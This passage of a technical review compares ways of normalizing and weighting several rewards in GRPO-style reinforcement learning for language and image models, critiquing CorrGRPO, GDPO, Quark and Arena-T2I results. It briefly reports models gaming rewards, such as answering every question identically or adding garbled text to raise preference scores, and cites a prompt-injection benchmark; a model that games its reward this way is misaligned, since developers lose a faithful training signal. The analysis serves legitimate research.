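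But the multiplier differs between prompts, so the method can change which reward matters more over the whole training set. Suppose one prompt has spreads of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and another has spreads of 0.2 and 0.5. If the rewards are uncorrelated, GRPO gives both prompts advantages with a standard deviation of 1, while CorrGRPO gives 1.46 on the first and 0.38 on the second. Helpfulness accounts for most of the variation on the first prompt and harmlessness on the second, so CorrGRPO shifts training towards helpfulness, the reward with the larger raw spread, while MO-GRPO shifts it towards harmlessness.

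CorrGRPO also does not keep GRPO's limit on the size of an advantage. Suppose two rewards have a correlation of −1 and spreads of 2.0 and 0.5. The total has a spread of 1.5, but the correlations add up to 0. The published code adds one millionth under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the denominator is 0.001 and the advantages are about 1,500 times their normal size.

CorrGRPO mostly did better than GRPO in experiments. On four coding benchmarks, it raised the average share of problems solved by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on model size. The largest gain was on LeetCode problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 24.1% after training with CorrGRPO, 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. On tool calls, the share of completely correct answers rose by 1.4 to 4.2 points, but the test had only 71 examples, so these gains are one to three extra correct answers.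 On a separate tool-calling benchmark, the gains were 1.1 to 3.9 points. On InjecAgent, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, the rate of successful attacks fell from 8.8% to 5.5% for the smallest model and by larger amounts for the other two.

Since the balance within each prompt was unchanged, these gains must come from the size of the updates and how they are spread across prompts. The coding reward suggests one way this could happen. Passing all the tests had a weight of 0.60, and correct formatting 0.05. GRPO scales every group to the same spread, so a prompt where the programs differ only in formatting produces advantages as large as those from a prompt where some programs pass and others fail. CorrGRPO keeps the formatting differences small. Dr. GRPO would also do that, without using correlations, but Hu and colleagues compared CorrGRPO only with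 GRPO and, on coding, with GDPO. When they added their denominator to GDPO, which had already put the rewards on similar scales, the coding average fell slightly, from 48.9% to 48.2%.

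## Tool calling, mathematics and code: summing first or normalizing first

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Olaleye, Hu and their colleagues used as a comparison, combines rewards in almost the same way as MO-GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed it in *GDPO* (2026) for training on several rewards at once, mostly ones a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or stays under a length limit.

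### Three steps

For each response to a prompt, GDPO computes the advantage as follows:

1. Z-score each reward over the $G$ responses in the group.
2. Multiply each z-score by that reward's weight and add the results.
3. Z-score these sums over every response to every prompt in the training batch.

The first two steps are MO-GRPO with weights. The z-scores in each group already average zero, so step 3 has no mean to remove and only divides all the advantages in the batch by one number. This leaves the exchange rates and the shares of influence unchanged, but stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. For example, three uncorrelated rewards with weights of 1 give sums with a standard deviation of about 1.73, which step 3 rescales to 1. After step 3, only the ratios of the weights matter. When Liu's team left step 3 out, training occasionally failed to converge.

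### Two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards

The paper's main argument against GRPO uses a group of two responses, A and B, and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The table gives B's advantage, which for GDPO is the value before step 3. A's advantage is the same number with the opposite sign.

| A passes | B passes | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | One | 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
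| Neither | Both | 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| One | Both | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Only the first | Only the second | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation here divides by $G-1$; dividing by $G$ would give 1 instead of 0.71. GRPO gives B the same advantage whether it passes one check or both, because it scales any gap between two totals to the same size. GDPO adds 0.71 to B's advantage for each check that only B passes, and nothing for a check on which A and B tie. Liu and colleagues argue that a response should get a stronger training signal for passing both checks than for passing one.

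In all four rows, the two methods agree on which response is better but differ in how much one prompt counts relative to others in the batch. GRPO would have the same problem with a single reward scored 0, 1 or 2, so having several rewards is not the cause.

The case for GDPO is stronger when the weights are unequal. Suppose A passes only the check weighted 0.9 and B passes only the check weighted 1.0. B is slightly better under these weights, but GRPO gives it the full advantage of 0.71, while GDPO gives it 0.07. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, also gives it a small advantage, 0.05.

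The paper's example with three responses does not work as described. Two responses pass only the first check and the third passes only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. Liu's team states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. But the z-scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so with equal weights they cancel. The same happens whenever two rewards add up to the same total for every response in the group, because one reward is then a constant minus the other.

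### Whether more distinct advantages make a better signal

Liu and colleagues also count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, which they treat as a measure of how expressive the training signal is. GDPO produces more than GRPO, and the gap grows with the number of responses or rewards.

For example, some of the extra values come from a group of four responses in which two pass only the first check, one passes only the second, and one passes neither.

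| Response | Total | GRPO | GDPO before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the first check | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Passes the first check | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Passes the second check | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Passes neither | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO scores the third response higher because it passed the check that fewer responses passed. This may be useful if rare successes are most worth learning from. But the developer gave both checks the same weight, and in another sample of four responses to the same prompt, fewer might pass the first check, which would reverse GDPO's ranking.

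Counting distinct advantages does not show whether the differences between them are useful or accidental. Adding a small random number to every reward would make nearly all advantages distinct but teach the model nothing. Dropping the division from GRPO slightly increases the count, but in the tool-calling experiment the resulting model did worse on the test than ordinary GRPO.

### Tool calling

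In the tool-calling task, a model reads a request, reasons about it and writes calls to external tools in a required format. Liu and colleagues followed the existing ToolRL recipe, using 4,000 training examples with known correct calls. They trained for 100 steps and sampled four responses per example. A format reward was 1 if the response had the required structure and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with those in the correct calls and mapped the result to a range from −3 to 3.

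The table gives averages over five training runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test of tool use.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% | 40.87% | 82.23% |

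Both models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct. GDPO led on every measure, with accuracy 2.6 points higher on the smaller model and 1.7 points higher on the larger. The paper does not report how much test scores varied between runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smallest gaps are, such as the 0.6-point lead in format on the 3B model.

Liu's team attributes the gain to the distinctions that GRPO loses. A simpler explanation may be that the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. If both rewards split evenly between their extremes and were uncorrelated, correctness would account for 97% of the variance of the total and format for 3%. Real correctness scores cluster more than that, but the imbalance is probably still large. Running ordinary GRPO with the correctness reward divided by 6 would have tested this explanation, but the paper includes no such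 run.

The 0% format score fits the same explanation. As in the translation experiments, dropping the division leaves the balance between rewards on any one prompt unchanged, so the failure must come from how much prompts count relative to one another. On a prompt where the four responses tie on correctness and two have the right format, the totals lie 0.5 above and below the mean. On a prompt where format is constant and correctness splits between −3 and 3, they lie 3 above and below it. GRPO's division gives both prompts advantages of ±0.87. Without it, the first prompt counts a sixth as much as the second. Training without the division raised the correctness reward about as far as GDPO did but never improved the format reward.

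### Mathematics under a length limit

In the mathematics experiment, both rewards were either 0 or 1, so unequal ranges cannot explain the results. One reward was for a correct final answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu's team trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. The hardest test was AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, and each model answered every problem 16 times. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the share of responses over the length limit.

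| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

"Untrained" here means before this round of training. All three models lost accuracy on AIME under both methods, but they also wrote far shorter solutions. GDPO leads by 6.3 points on the smallest model because it lost 0.4 points while GRPO lost 6.7. Whether shorter solutions justify the lost accuracy depends on how much the model costs to run, but GDPO gave up less accuracy for them than GRPO did.

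On easier tests, the accuracy gap was smaller and GDPO was not always ahead. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and the two tied in one. GDPO had fewer responses over the limit in all fifteen. The paper reports no repeated training runs for mathematics.

GDPO's better compliance with the length limit follows from how much each reward contributes to the total variance. Suppose 15 of 16 responses stay under the limit and 8 are correct. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, the length reward accounts for 19% of the variance of their raw sum. Z-scoring each reward first raises that share to 50%, so GDPO continues to discourage rare violations when GRPO has mostly stopped doing so. This does not explain why GDPO was also more accurate, since the correctness reward lost influence.

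Part of the accuracy gap on the smallest model may come from instability late in training. Under both methods, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell and then recovered. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to decline again and the longest responses in each batch became much longer, while correctness under GDPO kept improving. If the test scores come from the final checkpoint, an earlier GRPO checkpoint might have scored higher.

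### Changing the weight and changing the reward

Liu's team then tested whether developers can prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length. They kept the weight on correctness at 1, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with four different length weights, and repeated the sweep with a *conditioned* length reward, which is 1 only if the response is both short enough and correct. Each cell gives AIME accuracy and the share of responses over the limit.

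| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Halving the weight on the plain reward changed the share of long responses by 0.2 points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. Conditioning the reward at full weight changed it by 27 points under GRPO and 12 under GDPO. Conditioning also raised accuracy, which under GDPO ended above the model's 55.4% before training.

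Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. The length reward is much easier to improve than correctness, so training maximizes it first at almost any weight. A model can raise its length reward on every problem by writing less, but no single habit makes it right about both geometry and number theory. Even when two rewards have the same range and the same influence on each update, training can therefore move one of them much faster, and z-scoring doesn't prevent this because it equalizes their scale, not their difficulty.

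The normalization itself probably also reduces the effect of the weights. When all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, their totals under GRPO differ only by the length reward, so each total is either $w$ or 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$, so the model gets the same advantages for short answers whether the weight is 1 or 0.25.

GDPO keeps the weight in that situation but penalizes rare violations heavily. In the earlier group, with 15 short responses and 8 correct ones, staying under the limit is worth 4.0 and being correct is worth 1.9. Halving the length weight changes these values to 2.0 and 1.9, so a violation is still penalized slightly more than a wrong answer. At a weight of 0.25, where Liu's team saw a clear change, a violation is penalized about half as much as a wrong answer.

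A conditioned reward changes which responses compete. With the raw rewards and equal weights, the four possible outcomes score as follows:

| Response | Plain length reward | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With the plain reward, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. Conditioning the length reward on correctness makes the correct answer score higher, but it also removes any signal for brevity on problems the model always gets wrong. Such problems are more common on hard material, which fits the results with conditioning and GDPO at full weight, where 12.3% of responses went over the length limit on AIME but only 1.4% on MATH, an easier benchmark.

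Conditioning the length reward on correctness also makes it partly a correctness reward. If 8 of 16 answers are correct and 4 of those are short, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.58. The formula in MO-GRPO for two z-scored rewards then gives a correlation of 0.89 between correctness and the advantage, compared with 0.71 if the rewards were uncorrelated. Conditioning therefore puts more emphasis on correctness even if the developer leaves the reward weights unchanged.

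According to Liu's team, weights behave more predictably once the length reward is conditioned. This is clearer for GRPO, where each reduction in the weight increased the share of responses over the length limit. Under GDPO, nearly all of the increase came when the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75, and the next two reductions together added less than one percentage point. GDPO still balanced accuracy and length better than GRPO. At a weight of 0.25, it was more accurate on AIME, and its share of responses over the limit was 18 percentage points lower.

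### Code with three rewards

For programming, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems for 400 steps. The first reward was the fraction of test cases that a program passed. The second was a conditioned length reward, given only if the program passed every test. Some runs added a third reward for code that compiled and ran without an error. Each cell shows the share of test cases passed, the share of responses over the limit, and the share of programs with an error.

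| Test set | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2 / 5.2 / 25.0 | 68.3 / 5.0 / 23.5 | 68.1 / 11.2 / 20.3 | 67.8 / 8.5 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 63.2 / 14.2 / 14.1 | 65.8 / 14.3 / 13.2 | 65.6 / 19.3 / 3.9 | 65.6 / 15.8 / 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 68.1 / 18.1 / 7.0 | 71.2 / 18.4 / 5.6 | 69.5 / 16.9 / 2.5 | 69.4 / 13.6 / 1.8 |
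| Taco | 45.1 / 11.8 / 37.7 | 48.4 / 10.8 / 36.2 | 44.4 / 14.7 / 30.0 | 45.1 / 10.6 / 28.0 |

With two rewards, GDPO's pass rate on test cases was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher, with responses of about the same length. With three, its pass rate was only slightly higher, but its rate of long responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its error rate was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

Adding the error reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four test sets, most on Taco, while GRPO's rose on three of them. One possible reason is that GDPO normalizes each reward before summing, so adding a third reward at a weight of 1 reduces the relative weight of the other two, even if the new goal is meant to be minor. Under GRPO, a reward that rarely varies has little influence on the sum. On Codeforces, only 5 to 7% of programs had errors before the error reward was added, so a developer might well have wanted that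 reward to count for less.

### Two outside tests

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) compared normalizing two rewards before adding them with normalizing their sum, using rewards on different scales. They trained a model on mathematics without showing it correct answers. One reward was the fraction of sampled answers that agreed with a response's own answer, plus a small bonus for format. The other was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution. Each reward had a weight of 0.5. The comparison kept the prompts, random seeds and all other settings fixed.

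On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, normalizing first peaked at 73.0% and still scored 67.2% at step 280. Summing first peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. The two versions' update sizes did not match exactly, although the paper assumes they did. With weights of 0.5 and uncorrelated rewards, normalizing first gives advantages with a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with 1 for summing first. That difference seems too small to explain the 21-point gap on its own.

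Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward pushed on the probabilities of the generated tokens. Self-certainty pushed 10 to 20 times as hard as agreement when the rewards were summed first, and similarly hard when they were normalized first. If the rewards are uncorrelated, a tenfold ratio gives self-certainty a 99% share of influence. The measurement confirms that the imbalance reached the gradient but adds little independent evidence, because each reward's push is proportional to its spread by construction.

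This is the more useful of the outside tests because it isolates one change and because neither reward was safe alone, so letting either dominate was risky. Training only on self-certainty led to short, repetitive text and a score of 0%. Training only on agreement also led to 0%, after the model learned to give the same answer to everything it was asked about a problem, right or wrong. But the result comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one run per version. Normalizing first was also not enough without a penalty on a small set of tokens, which both versions in the comparison had. When that penalty was removed, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

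Verma (2026) reports a failure in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, a book of training logs. He was training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward had five parts: overlap with the correct answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. He z-scored each part within the group and then combined them. Like NVIDIA, he calls his method GDPO, in his case short for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. He describes it as his own and separate from NVIDIA's, though the central step is the same.

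| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five separately z-scored rewards | Failed, no score recorded |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Crashed or unstable, no score recorded |
| G3 | Strategy rewards that depend on correctness | No learning, out of memory near step 213 |
| G4 | Rewards for useful searches within a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma blames a diluted correctness signal and correlated rewards, whose gradients he thinks partly cancelled. Dilution is plausible, since correctness would have 20% of the influence if five uncorrelated z-scored rewards were weighted equally. Positively correlated rewards reinforce each other in a sum rather than cancel, but good searches also cost more, so the cost reward may well have opposed the quality rewards.

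These runs deserve much less weight than the controlled comparison. Two have no scores, one ran out of memory, and the later versions changed the rewards. The baseline is also uncertain, because its accuracy on one set of questions was 66.7% when tested with about 36 questions, but 55.6% and 44.0% in two later evaluations with 500 questions. The logs still give reason to avoid giving five goals equal influence when one of them is the point of the task. Verma responded by counting the secondary rewards only when the answer was good, which is similar to the conditioned length reward that worked for Liu's team.

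### Settings in training libraries

Liu's team published GDPO code for Hugging Face's TRL, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, and verl, which the team used for its own experiments. Similar-looking options in these libraries can affect the balance between rewards differently.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of TRL recipes for reproducing published methods, lists the setting `scale_rewards="batch"`, which replaces the group's standard deviation with one computed over the whole batch. Like step 3 of GDPO, this setting acts on the combined total, so it does not replace normalizing each reward first. Like Dr. GRPO, it gives more weight to prompts whose total rewards vary more.

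The Dr. GRPO recipe on the same page sets `loss_type="dr_grpo"` but not `scale_rewards`, so a developer who wants to remove the division by the group's standard deviation should check that option separately. The page also marks dynamic sampling, which filters out groups whose responses all score the same, as unsupported in TRL. Liu's team used dynamic sampling in its mathematics and coding runs, so TRL's standard trainer would not reproduce those runs exactly.

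Verma's setup used `adv_estimator=gdpo` to select the per-reward method, along with a list of reward names and their weights. Verma and NVIDIA use the same abbreviation for separate methods, so readers cannot tell from the name alone whether an implementation includes the final division over the batch.

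## A learned preference score combined with a checklist: which responses set the scale

GDPO z-scores each reward over the responses to one prompt. The mean and standard deviation can also come from the whole training batch, or from responses collected before training. The choice matters when a developer adds a learned preference score to a checklist score. A preference score has no upper or lower limit, and its zero can differ arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. A checklist score is the fraction of yes-or-no requirements that a response meets, so it lies between 0 and 1. Three systems from 2026 combine these two kinds of reward, and each takes its statistics from a different set of responses.

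### Variance between prompts and within them

The score of response $j$ to prompt $p$ is the average score for that prompt plus a deviation, $r_{pj}=m_p+e_{pj}$. The deviations average zero on every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the prompt averages and the variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2=\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the standard deviation of the prompt averages, and $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ is the average variance among responses to the same prompt. All responses to a prompt share the same $m_p$, so only the within-prompt part of the score affects how they rank. Z-scoring over many prompts still divides by $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$, which leaves a within-prompt spread of $\sigma_{\text{within}}/\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$.

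Suppose a preference score and a checklist marked out of 10 both have a pooled standard deviation of 2. The between-prompt standard deviation is 1.8 for the preference score and 0.6 for the checklist, so their within-prompt standard deviations are $\sqrt{4-3.24}\approx0.87$ and $\sqrt{4-0.36}\approx1.91$. Pooled z-scoring halves these to 0.44 and 0.95. If the two scores are uncorrelated within prompts and have equal weights, the checklist contributes 83% of the combined score's within-prompt variance and the preference score contributes 17%. Z-scoring within each prompt would make each contribute 50%.

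Prompt averages on a checklist vary because some prompts are harder than others. Prompt averages of a Bradley-Terry score also contain the arbitrary offset $c(x)$. A second reward model could fit the same comparisons equally well but have a between-prompt standard deviation of 3.6, which would make its pooled standard deviation 3.7. The preference score's share of influence would then drop from 17% to 6%, although both reward models agree on every comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

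### Quark: statistics frozen before training

*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question-answering model trained at Alibaba. The rewards include Bradley-Terry models for correctness and usefulness, checklists based on clinical guidelines, a model of users' likes and dislikes, and rules for formatting and citations. One citation rule adds a point for naming a source correctly and subtracts a point for inventing one.

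Before reinforcement learning starts, the supervised model answers a set of validation questions. The team measures the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward on those answers and keeps both fixed, much as Ziegler's team had done at OpenAI with a single reward. During training, the normalized score is

$$\tilde r_k=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

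where $\delta$ is a limit such as 5. The team multiplies each normalized score by a weight, adds the results and passes the total to GRPO.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, without normalization, rewards with a large numerical range would outweigh small but important ones. Second, statistics measured during training would fluctuate in the early steps, when the model changes fastest, so the objective would keep changing.

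Clipping z-scores at the limit $\delta$ reduces the penalty for rare failures. If 1% of the supervised model's answers fail a pass-or-fail check, the standard deviation is about 0.10, and a failure has a z-score of about −10. Setting $\delta$ to 5 raises that to −5 and cuts the gap between passing and failing roughly in half. A limit of 5 clips failures on any check that fewer than about 4% of the supervised model's answers fail. Clipping is meant for extreme outliers, but in medicine a rare failure may be the most important one.

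Freezing the statistics did not freeze the exchange rates, because the weights changed during training. The first scheme the team tried adjusts the weights $\lambda_k$ until every reward contributes equally, where the contribution is

$$P_k=\frac{\lambda_k\,\bar r_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,\bar r_j}$$

and $\bar r_k$ is the reward's average over the batch. This is a poor measure of influence, because adding a constant to a reward changes its average without changing which response scores higher. If the averages are those of the normalized scores, they also start near zero. Two rewards with equal weights and averages of 0.02 and −0.01 would have "contributions" of 200% and −100%.

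In training, the weights and scores swung sharply, and one reward, for calling an image search, collapsed. Xu's team attributes this to the weighting scheme, which didn't account for how hard each skill is to learn. As soon as formatting improved, the scheme cut its weight, the model lost the skill, and the weight rose again. The unstable measure may also have contributed.

The replacement scheme multiplies a base weight by three factors:

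$$\lambda_k=\lambda_k^{\text{base}}\cdot e^{\alpha\max(0,\,T_k-\bar s_k)}\cdot e^{\beta\max(0,\,0.5-\bar p_k)}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k}|\rho_{kj}|}$$

The first factor is large while the average score $\bar s_k$ is below a target $T_k$. The second is large when $\bar p_k$, the average score converted to a probability, is below one half. The last lowers the weight of rewards that correlate with others. In the translation example with two accuracy metrics correlated at 0.8, the last factor would be 0.56 for each metric and 1 for readability, the same coefficients as the full inverse of the correlation matrix. But because it uses the absolute value of the correlation, the last factor also lowers the weights of two negatively correlated rewards, whereas the full inverse would raise them.

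The weights on helpfulness and honesty were above 6 in the first 100 steps and then declined smoothly. A raw point of honesty therefore counted more early in training than later, even though $\sigma_k$ was fixed. At least the change followed a rule the developers had written down and did not depend on how varied the latest answers were.

Senior physicians compared the resulting models on 100 difficult cases without knowing which model had written which answer. The replacement scheme won 32 comparisons against the equal-contribution scheme, lost 15 and tied 53. The physicians found 9 severe errors under the replacement scheme and 21 under equal contribution. A version of equal contribution with additional instruction fine-tuning had 13, and chance could explain the difference between 13 and 9. Both schemes use scores normalized with frozen statistics, so these comparisons test how to set the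 weights but not the effect of freezing.

A separate offline test shows that a common scale does not prevent trade-offs. The supervised baseline scored 0.770 on honesty and the model trained on normalized rewards scored 0.830. Adding a helpfulness reward based on users' likes and dislikes lowered the honesty score to 0.779.

### Arena-T2I Hard: separate statistics for every prompt

In image generation, the checklist measures whether a picture contains what the user asked for. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, which a second model answers by looking at the image. Some questions depend on others and count as failed if the earlier question fails. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", a picture with only a blue chair scores 2 out of 5. It passes the questions about the chair's presence and color but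 fails the one about the cat's presence, and so also fails those about the cat's color and position.

The team first trained image models on one reward at a time. Training FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image model, for 1,250 steps on PickScore, a Bradley-Terry model of people's preferences between images, lowered the checklist score by 1.1%. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. The rewards conflicted much more on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a stronger preference model, HPSv3. Training on HPSv3 raised its score by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%.

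Only the direction of the changes in PickScore and HPSv3 means much. A percentage change depends on where zero is, and a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero. Checklist percentages don't have this problem, since a score of 0 means the image met none of the requirements.

Ban and colleagues train on both rewards by sampling 24 images per prompt and applying the first two steps of GDPO with both weights at 1, so each reward's mean and standard deviation come from that prompt's images alone. Without this normalization, they explain, the reward with the larger variance within a group would dominate the total, making the weights very hard to tune. On FLUX.1-dev, training on both rewards raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%.

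That result shows that training on both rewards helps, but it doesn't show that normalization was necessary. The direct test compared group z-scoring with a raw sum on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 1,000 steps, again with equal weights. Gemini-3-flash, acting as judge, compared the two models' images for 1,000 new prompts.

| Judged on | Group z-scoring wins | Raw sum wins |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 51.3% | 48.7% |
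| Aesthetics | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| Faithfulness to the prompt | 42.8% | 57.2% |

The overall lead is too small to rely on. In a later study by some of the same researchers, win rates on 1,000 prompts had 95% confidence intervals of about ±2.5 points. The deficit on faithfulness is larger, although the team extracted those verdicts from the judge's written reasoning with keyword rules that failed on 30 to 40% of the judgements. This comparison does not support the abstract's claim of a strictly better trade-off between faithfulness and aesthetics than a naive weighted sum achieves.

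The checklist probably had the larger within-prompt spread in the raw sum. Z-scoring would then have moved influence from faithfulness to PickScore, which is consistent with the results. A developer who cared mostly about faithfulness would have preferred the raw sum here, or a higher weight on the checklist after normalization.

The team also tried z-scoring every question separately and adding the results. This makes the checklist's influence grow with its length. On a prompt with the median number of questions, 17, the checklist would account for 94% of the variance if the questions and PickScore were all uncorrelated. This version beat ordinary group z-scoring on faithfulness by 57.2% to 42.8% but lost to it overall, 47.2% to 52.8%. It also lost to the raw sum on faithfulness, so giving the checklist more influence did not always make images more faithful.

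Putting rewards on a common scale also can't add information about a quality that none of them measures. The team trained the same image model on PickScore, HPSv3 and two other learned scores, with weights chosen to balance their scales. The trained model won only 38.2% of comparisons against the untrained model. When the team trained on PickScore and the checklist instead, people preferred the trained model's images to the untrained model's in 55.9% of 760 votes.

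### A later text-to-image system: statistics from the current batch

Later the same year, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) kept the preference score and the faithfulness checklist and added a second checklist for things the user did not want. The second checklist applies only to the 3,140 of 10,000 training prompts that call for strict adherence, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background". The preference score came from either PickScore or a new model trained on about 5 million votes.

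The team describes its normalization as following GDPO, but the mean and standard deviation come from the whole batch of 48 prompts with 24 images each:

$$z_k=\frac{r_k-\mu_k^{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_k^{\text{batch}}+\varepsilon},\qquad R=\bar z_{\text{pref}}+z_{\text{faith}}+g\,z_{\text{constraint}}$$

Here $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others, and $\bar z_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score after any veto. The team then subtracts each prompt's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals over the batch. Ban and colleagues say that normalizing each reward separately keeps any one from dominating because of its scale. But they subtract the prompt's average only after the separate divisions, so variance between prompts has already affected the balance between the rewards.

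The veto targets two tricks the model had learned: adding garbled text, and making pictures photorealistic when the user asked for another style. If a detector finds either one, a positive preference z-score becomes 0 and a negative one stays the same. An image gets no bonus for avoiding the tricks.

The cutoff at 0 is the average over all prompts in the batch, so the veto's effect can depend on the prompt. Suppose three images for one prompt have preference z-scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the highest-scoring image contains garbled text. The veto lowers its score to 0, making it the worst of the three. On another prompt, the scores are −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5, and the highest-scoring image also contains garbled text. The veto does nothing, and that image still has the best preference score. The difference between the two prompts could come entirely from $c(x)$. Subtracting each prompt's mean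 before applying the veto would treat both prompts alike.

Even so, the veto worked much better than adding the detectors' verdicts as another reward. The table shows win rates against the untrained FLUX.2-dev, a newer and larger image model. The learned reward was the newly trained preference model, and Gemini-3.5-flash judged the comparisons.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% |
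| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% |
| The *Arena-T2I Hard* rewards, reimplemented | 58.9% |
| Three rewards, second checklist on all prompts | 60.5% |
| Three rewards, second checklist on strict prompts only | 64.2% |
| The same with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% |
| The same with detectors as a veto | 63.5% |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the batch statistics. The *Arena-T2I Hard* version lacks the second checklist, so its lower win rate is weak evidence about whether group or batch statistics are better. With PickScore as the preference model, the gap nearly disappeared under the same judge (57.7% versus 58.1%). Each run also used a single random seed.

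The full system raised FLUX.2-dev's rating from about 1,133 to 1,202 points on the public Arena leaderboard, where people vote between images without knowing which model made them. The model that scored 1,202 was made by averaging the parameters of two models, one trained with the veto and one without.

### What changes as the model learns

The three sources of statistics give different results once training changes the spreads. Suppose the model in the variance example, which used a preference score and a checklist out of 10, learns to satisfy most requirements, which halves the checklist's within-prompt spread from 1.91 to 0.95. Everything else stays the same, and both weights are 1.

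| Statistics from | Preference points that one checklist point offsets | Checklist's share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before training | 1.00 → 1.00 | 83% → 54% |
| Current batch | 1.00 → 1.77 | 83% → 79% |
| Each prompt's group | 0.46 → 0.91 | 50% → 50% |

Normalizing the preference score with frozen statistics fixes how many checklist points one raw preference point is worth, whereas group statistics keep the preference score's influence constant. Batch statistics nearly keep that influence constant in this example, but the pooled variance includes variance between prompts, which didn't shrink along with the variance within prompts.

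Frozen statistics suit a developer who knows how much a raw point should count. If a missed drug warning should outweigh the same amount of helpfulness at the end of training as at the start, the divisor should not shrink as warnings become more reliable. The developer has to measure the statistics again after retraining a reward model. If a reward never varied among the original answers, its standard deviation is zero, and the developer has to choose a divisor by hand.

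Group statistics suit a developer who wants each reward to influence training on every prompt and who can sample many responses per prompt. If scores are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 15% with 24 responses and about 40% with four. With four, how much a point of preference score counts relative to a checklist point therefore depends heavily on which responses the model happened to produce.

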